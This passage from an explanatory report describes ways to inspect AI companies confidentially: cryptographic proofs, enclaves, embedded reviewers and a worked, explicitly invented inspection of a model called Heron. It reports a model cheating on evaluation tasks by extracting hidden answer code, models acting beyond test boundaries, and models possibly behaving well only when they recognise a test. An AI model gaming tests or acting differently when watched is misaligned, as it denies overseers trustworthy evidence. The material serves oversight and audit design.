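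If an evaluator can accept a weaker guarantee, the company can produce a proof much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to a record of every step of the calculation and then reveals a few steps chosen at random. This reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds, including on a model with 7 billion parameters. The check would probably catch a substitute model, because almost every step would differ, but it might miss a change to a few steps. The evaluator also sees the numbers in the revealed steps, so repeated checks could gradually expose parts of the model.

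*TOPLOC* uses compact fingerprints of a model's activations to detect changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. In its developers' tests, it detected every change and raised no false alarms. But the checker needs the weights, because she has to run the model herself to compare the activations. TOPLOC therefore suits a public model that an outside company runs for its customers, but not a secret model that the evaluator may not copy.

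### Calculating with encrypted data

With FlashProve, the company still sees the evaluator's questions because it runs the model on them. Two other techniques can hide the questions from the company and the weights from the evaluator.

In secure multiparty computation, the participants split each secret number into random-looking shares and give one to each computer. For example, they could split 7 into 52 and −45. Neither share alone reveals the 7, but together they add up to it. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares. To multiply them, the computers must exchange disguised messages, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for every token. In 2023, a system called Puma took about five minutes to produce a single token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Later systems are faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* adds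 a check to this kind of calculation and reports that the checked calculation runs about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The comparison predates FlashProve. The participants must also prevent anyone from collecting enough shares to reconstruct the secrets. This is simple with two computers if the company runs one and the evaluator runs the other. Some faster systems use a third computer, whose operator must not collude with either side.

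Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages. The evaluator encrypts her questions with her own key and sends them to the company. The company runs its model on the encrypted text without decrypting it and returns an answer that only she can decrypt. This would suit an agency with classified questions and a company that won't let its weights leave the building. But each operation takes far more computation on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones. In 2024, a system called THOR needed 10 minutes on a graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. Maverick uses more than 150 times as many parameters for each token.

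Encryption alone also doesn't prove which model the company ran. The company could run a safer model on the encrypted questions, and the evaluator would receive a readable answer from the wrong model. To rule this out, the company would have to combine the encryption with a commitment and a proof, which takes even more computation. For a frontier-size model, an enclave is currently much more practical.

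### What a proof cannot show

Even a flawless proof shows only that a particular model gave particular answers. If the evaluator asked 500 easy questions, the company could prove a perfect score that is almost no evidence of safety. The proof would also be valid if the model recognised the test and behaved well during it. The evaluator therefore needs as much skill in designing tests as she would without cryptography.

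The evaluator also has to make sure the company committed to the right model. This resembles the problem of finding a genuine reference warhead and has a similar solution. She could open an ordinary customer account, save some answers, and then ask the company to prove that they came from the model she tested. Customers could do the same. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) lists this check among Anthropic's suggested uses. The check doesn't work for a model that only employees use, unless the evaluator can collect answers inside the company.

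A proof about one model doesn't rule out others, just as a country that dismantles 100 genuine warheads might have 20 more hidden in a tunnel. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to check that a company's chips are serving customers instead of training a more powerful model. But 孙 points out that the company could train another model at the same time, since the proofs only show that the declared work took place. The regulator would also need to know how many chips the company has, where they are, and how much work each could do, which a proof about a model's answers can't show.

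In principle, a company could also commit to its training data and prove that it had trained a model on that data using a stated procedure. Cost is a much greater problem here than for a test, because a large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a proof that cost even ten times as much would be unaffordable. A proof would also not show whether the procedure was wise. The company could prove that it had applied a grader correctly even if that grader rewarded deception.

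Zero-knowledge proofs are even less able to verify staff conduct. A company can prove that a monitoring program classified a conversation as harmless, but not that an engineer investigated the program's alarms or that managers listened to her. It could also prove the monitor's output for every conversation it recorded, yet omit a week when the monitor was off.

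## What the cases share and where they differ

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm which model gave an answer but not whether anyone responded to an alarm. An interviewer can ask staff about the alarm, but has no good way to confirm which model was used. Most inspections will therefore need several methods. To combine them, a company and its inspectors have to know what each method protects and whom it relies on.

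| Case | Who inspects | What they see | What leaves the room | Who can block publication | What happens on refusal | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger clean teams | Selected staff, lawyers and consultants | A competitor's raw prices, costs and contracts | Averages and summaries that lawyers have checked | Both companies, since nothing is meant for the public | The buyer can lower its offer or walk away | The team and the lawyers |
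| Chemical and nuclear sites | International officials | Buildings, equipment and samples, with unrelated secrets covered | A report to governments; detailed evidence stays at the agency | Nobody; the host can only propose cuts | The host must offer another way to answer the question | The inspectors, and governments willing to act on a refusal |
| Rival companies | Other nuclear operators; OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Plants at work; finished models | Private ratings for plants; published scores for models | The nuclear industry's own body; each AI company published its own results | Other executives complain, or there is no test | The rival's staff |
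| Government testing | Officials, some with clearances | Models, often with weaker safeguards | Levels and comparisons; some results stay secret | The government | Nothing in the US; a fine in the EU | The agency and whoever oversees it |
| METR's reviews | Staff of a non-profit | Internal models or records, and employees | Conclusions, plus the evidence the company clears | Nobody in the two main reviews; the company in some smaller ones | METR can usually report it | METR |
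| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four outside organisations | Selected models and records, some staff | Redacted reports; one assessor's full findings go to a board committee | OpenAI, for results on internal models in one agreement | The assessor can report it | The assessors, and OpenAI when it selects the material |
| Secure enclaves | An evaluator, through an agreed program | Only the program's output | A score or a set of answers | Whoever the contract names | There is no test | The chip makers, the code reviewers and whoever holds the machine |
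| Zero-knowledge proofs | Anyone with the checking software | A proof and a fingerprint of the model | The proof | Nobody, once the company has released it | The claim stays unproved | The people who wrote and checked the software |

### People, places, data and outputs

Each method protects secrets by limiting who sees the evidence, where they see it, how much they see, or what they may take away. A clean team limits who sees the evidence, and a locked room for source code limits where they see it. Arms inspectors see less when they open only a random selection of rooms, and an enclave limits the output inspectors can take away, sometimes to a single number.

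A strict limit in one area can make up for a looser one in another. Anthropic could give six METR employees wide access to its data partly because the data stays on Anthropic's laptops. OpenAI's programme restricts all four areas, which helps explain why some of its assessors say they can't do the job properly.

Evaluators also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in its confidentiality rules. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to each other. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a company's name in a calendar entry shown on a meeting room's display. Even denying access to a certain model can give a secret away, because someone who hears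 enough denials can work out which model METR does have.

### Fixed questions and surprises

Machines protect secrets well when both sides can agree beforehand on the question to be answered. A warhead detector has to report only whether two objects match, and an enclave can count a model's harmful answers to 500 prompts. Machines work less well when inspectors later find that they needed to ask a different question.

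In June 2026, for example, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) put the time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure robust. An enclave that returned only a score would have reported one of these numbers, depending on a rule set before the test. The inspectors would not have learned about the cheating, which was arguably the more important finding.

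Judging a company's practices involves such surprises all the time. A log may contain a gap with an innocent explanation that only someone who can ask the engineer will discover. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." No approved program can do that, because whoever wrote it would already have to know about the blind spot.

### Where protection and public proof part ways

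Protecting a secret and proving a claim rarely conflict until an inspector writes her report. A company that trusts the security of its locked room can put more files in it, which gives the inspector more evidence and makes her more certain. The two aims conflict at publication, because a reader needs the same evidence to check her conclusion that a competitor wants.

The company's contractual rights are a poor guide to how much evidence reaches the published report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contract terms that required outside testers to get written approval before publishing and treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. METR's June test took place on similar terms. METR changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information,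 so readers should not treat the test as formal oversight.

Anthropic had even broader rights over an October review of the part of its risk report about models acting against their developers' intentions, and could have vetoed the whole review. It removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Sixteen days later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR could freely state its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. The commercial value of the evidence mattered more than the strength of the veto. The October reviewers had read only the risk report, while the November team had used figures that competitors would pay for.

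Zero-knowledge proofs largely avoid the conflict because anyone can check one without learning the secret. But they work only for narrow statements, and a company has to make a precise claim before anyone can prove it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole inspections around such claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying was premature. She argued that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly check, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

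Cotra seems right about loss of control. Some other claims are simpler, and the inspection below deals with two of them.

### An invented inspection

Larkmoor, its model Heron and all figures about them are invented. Larkmoor released Heron 90 days ago, and customers have since sent it 900 million requests. The company claims the model it tested for biological misuse is the one it released, and that its safeguards ran on all traffic. An independent inspection body agrees to check both claims.

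The claim about testing needs rewording before anyone signs a contract. People who test for biological misuse usually want a version without safeguards, and OpenAI gave its biological testers models with and without them. Training a model to stop refusing changes its weights, so the version without safeguards can't be the same file as the released one. The inspectors therefore split the claim into two checks: whether the released file is the one whose safeguards Larkmoor tested, and whether the version without safeguards contains about as much biological knowledge as the released one.

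"All traffic" is also vague, so Larkmoor lists in a schedule to the contract every route by which a request can reach Heron: its app, its API, an overnight batch service for large jobs, and employees' own use.

The inspection body sends four people. An engineer compares files and runs the technical tests, an analyst works on the logs, and a former financial auditor reads documents and interviews staff. The fourth is a biosecurity specialist on loan from a government laboratory, which also supplies the test questions. Only the specialist reads dangerous answers, and only the engineer learns details of Heron's architecture. Nobody on the team comes from a competitor or is discussing a job at any AI company. The engineer may not develop models for any AI company for a year after the inspection, and the body pays her during that year. An arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes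 over access or redactions within five days.

The method depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Larkmoor's version | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Two files are identical | The file it tested is on its servers | Compare hashes on servers chosen at random |
| An answer came from a particular model | Customers get that file | Zero-knowledge proofs of answers collected through ordinary accounts |
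| A model behaves a certain way on set questions | Heron gives little help with biological weapons | Secure enclave |
| Something happened every time | The safeguards ran on all traffic | A full count, then a random sample |
| People acted properly | Staff kept the safeguards on and followed up alarms | Document review, then interviews |

Before the release, Larkmoor gave the inspection body a hash of the file whose safeguards it had tested. The engineer now picks 59 of Larkmoor's servers at random and computes the hash of the file on each. A dishonest company could rig a server to report the expected hash, so she also wants evidence from the customer's side.

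For this, the inspection body has been sending Heron four short requests a day since its release, through accounts that look like any customer's. It now has 360 answers and asks Larkmoor to prove that they came from the file with the deposited hash. This is the most optimistic part of the example, because no AI company has announced plans to use such proofs for its commercial models. Larkmoor would need a system like Anthropic's FlashProve, and would have to run Heron using whole-number arithmetic and turn off the randomness in its choice of words for these requests. At FlashProve's published speed, one graphics chip would produce the 360 proofs in just under an hour, and the engineer could check them in less than two hours. Afterwards Larkmoor knows which accounts belonged to the inspectors, so the inspectors need new accounts for the next inspection. If Larkmoor can't produce proofs, the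 inspectors have to rely on the servers and say so.

The biological test runs in an enclave, on a machine rented from a cloud provider with no stake in Larkmoor. The laboratory has written 800 questions, of which it uses 500 and keeps the rest in reserve. The enclave runs the questions on the unprotected version of Heron and then on the released one with all its filters. It also gives both versions a test of ordinary biology that neither would refuse. If the unprotected version did much worse on this test than the released one, Larkmoor might have weakened it to make Heron look harmless.

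An unprotected model is dangerous in itself, and the enclave keeps its weights encrypted. Irregular, an AI security company, considers this kind of hardware promising for protecting the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. The machine also has no internet connection. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of their cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests deliberately use lowered safeguards.

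### How many records to check

The best way to begin checking "all traffic" is to count the requests. Every request enters through Larkmoor's gateway, which numbers it. The safeguards are mainly a filter that scores each request for danger and records the score beside the request's number. A program can compare the gateway's list with the filter's and print any number that has no score, without anyone reading a customer's message.

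A score in the list may still be wrong or meaningless. Someone could have set the filter to pass everything, or filled in missing scores later. To find out, the analyst has to open individual records, rerun the filter on the stored request and compare the results. She can't do this by hand for 900 million records, so she takes a random sample.

If a fraction *p* of the records is faulty, *n* random records are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% are faulty, the chance that 59 records are all sound is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. For the same probability, the analyst needs about 299 records if 1% are faulty and about 2,995 if 0.1% are. As a rule of thumb, she can estimate the sample size by dividing 3 by the fraction she wants to detect. The size of the whole list hardly matters as long as it is much larger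 than the sample.

If the analyst misses one fault in five, a fault rate of 1% looks to her like 0.8%, and she needs 373 records instead of 299.

A clean sample of 299 would make a fault rate of 1% or more unlikely, but it would not prove the claim, because 1% of Heron's traffic is nine million requests. One faulty record would be hard to interpret, since it could be an isolated mistake or reflect a fault rate of about 1.6%. The analyst would then draw a larger sample, concentrating on the day and route where she found the fault.

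This assumes that Larkmoor can't alter or omit records. To guard against changes, Larkmoor computes a hash of its logs every hour, includes the previous hour's hash in the calculation, and sends the result to the inspection body. If anyone later edits an old record, that hour's hash and every later one stop matching. The analyst draws her sample only after she has received the last hash, so Larkmoor can't alter the records she is going to open.

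Hashes cannot reveal requests that were never logged. To check for these, the inspection body can also use its 360 planted requests, since it knows when it sent each one and can look for it in the log. If the gateway had left out 1% of requests at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one planted request was missing. The auditor also compares the number of logged requests with the number Larkmoor billed, which the company's finance department has good reason to keep accurate.

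### Rules for a dangerous finding

The contract sets out what happens if Heron gives real help with a biological weapon. The answers leave the enclave encrypted with a key that only the specialist holds. He reads them at the laboratory, on a computer with no network connection. Once he has seen enough to grade an answer, he does not ask the model for more detail.

If the released version gives dangerous help, the specialist tells one named person at Larkmoor the same day. The specialist describes the weakness in general terms, without the wording of the question, so that Larkmoor can fix the safeguards but not train Heron on the test. Larkmoor has 14 days to fix the problem, and the arbitrator can extend the deadline once, to 30 days. The inspectors then test again with reserve questions. They can inform the government at any time without Larkmoor's permission, and must do so at once if customers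 appear to be exploiting the weakness.

The public report must not mention the weakness while it is unfixed. Once the deadline has passed, the report has to say that the inspectors found a weakness and whether Larkmoor fixed it in time. If Larkmoor didn't, the government decides whether to demand that it withdraw the model. Without the deadline, a weakness that Larkmoor can't fix would give it a reason to keep the report secret forever.

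### The public and the restricted report

In this example, the count finds a gap. The public report reads:

> The Heron file that Larkmoor runs for customers is the one whose safeguards it tested. The inspectors found this file on all 59 servers they chose at random, and Larkmoor proved that it produced 360 answers collected through ordinary accounts. Larkmoor measured Heron's knowledge of dangerous biology on a separate version without safeguards. Training records and a comparison test support its claim that this version has about as much knowledge as the released one. For six days, the overnight batch service processed 2.1 million requests, 0.23% of the total, without the safeguards. Larkmoor has closed this gap and screened the stored requests. The inspectors also found a weakness in the safeguards, which Larkmoor fixed in nine days, and the fix held in a second test. Larkmoor declined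 to show the inspectors the filter's code but ran their examples through the filter, which answered their question. It removed one paragraph about Heron's architecture from this report. The inspectors consider the cut justified, and no conclusion depends on the missing text.

A sample of 299 records would have had only an even chance of including an unscreened request, so the inspectors could easily have missed the gap without the full count.

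The restricted report has two parts, because the people who need to know about Larkmoor's management have no need for information about weapons. The commercial part goes to the oversight committee of Larkmoor's board and to the arbitrator:

On day 41 an engineer moved the batch service to new servers and copied an old settings file that did not call the filter. The alarm for missing scores covered only the app and the API. On day 44 two employees noticed that the filter was handling fewer requests, but their manager assumed that demand had fallen. Larkmoor restored the filter on day 47.

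The hazard part goes to the government laboratory and Larkmoor's head of biological safety:

> With its safeguards on, Heron gave harmful help on 2 of 500 questions, numbers 212 and 407. The laboratory holds the questions and the sealed transcripts. Among the 2.1 million unscreened requests, Larkmoor found 31 that the filter would have stopped. The specialist considers three of them serious and has passed the account details to the authorities.

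The auditor found the gap in the logs but learned about the two employees from interviews. Their story matters more for the future than the settings file because it suggests that Larkmoor's staff notice problems and its managers explain them away. The committee receives the story without names, and the contract forbids Larkmoor from punishing anyone for answering an inspector honestly.

The commercial part becomes public after two years, except for anything Larkmoor can show is still a trade secret. The two-year limit follows a clause in one of the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, under which most confidential information loses its protection after that time. The hazard part stays confidential indefinitely.

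### Staff and weeks

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment covered a broad question and that the team worked through staffing data and employee surveys. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI could take almost four times as much work. Larkmoor's two claims are much narrower, but checking them requires more technical preparation.

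A reasonable estimate is ten weeks. Two people spend three weeks agreeing on the schedule of systems and reviewing the enclave's code with Larkmoor. All four then work on the inspection for four weeks: one and a half people on the logs, one on the files and proofs, half a person on the enclave test, and one on documents and interviews. Two of them then spend three weeks writing the reports and settling the redactions. The total is 28 person-weeks, close to METR's.

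The three weeks of preparation are the least certain part of the estimate. That figure depends on a standard contract existing and on Larkmoor already sending out its hashes. A first inspection could easily take twice as long. OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating access more than two weeks after they announced their pilot.

### Two ways the inspection could fail

Larkmoor's list of routes might be incomplete. Suppose a cloud company also sells Heron from its own servers, and Larkmoor left that route out of the schedule because it regards those requests as the cloud company's traffic. The requests never pass through Larkmoor's gateway, so the gateway's list and the filter's list still match. The inspectors would find every record in the sample sound and confirm a false claim.

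If the inspectors had bought some of their 360 requests from the cloud company, they would notice that those requests were missing from Larkmoor's logs. The inspection body should therefore buy access in every way that Larkmoor or its partners advertise. Planted requests can't reveal a private deal with a single large customer, but the auditor might find it in the accounts as income with no matching requests in the logs. He should also ask engineers and sales staff whether anyone uses Heron without going through the gateway, and be free to choose whom he asks.

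The restricted report and the transcripts could also leak, most likely from the inspection body or the laboratory. The two security incidents at METR in 2026 show how such a leak might begin. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine when a programming error silently switched off the machine's login check. An attacker asked an agent for its key to an AI company's models, then used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that it was slow to notice because its tests often use models heavily and the free credits had no spending limit.

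In May, METR accidentally left its database searchable by the public. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had included transcripts from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that attackers had used the flaw, although a group targeting METR at the time had probed the same page.

In both cases the stolen or exposed material was in a place where METR's rules did not allow anything sensitive. The inspectors of Larkmoor should therefore assume that someone will eventually put a file in the wrong place. They can add a unique, harmless phrase to each reader's copy of the restricted report, then search for these phrases on the internet and, every night, on their own systems. If one turns up where it shouldn't, they know whose copy it came from. They can also store a decoy transcript that nobody has a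 reason to open, with an alarm that alerts someone outside the team if it is opened. Neither measure would detect an engineer who later described Heron's architecture to a new employer from memory.
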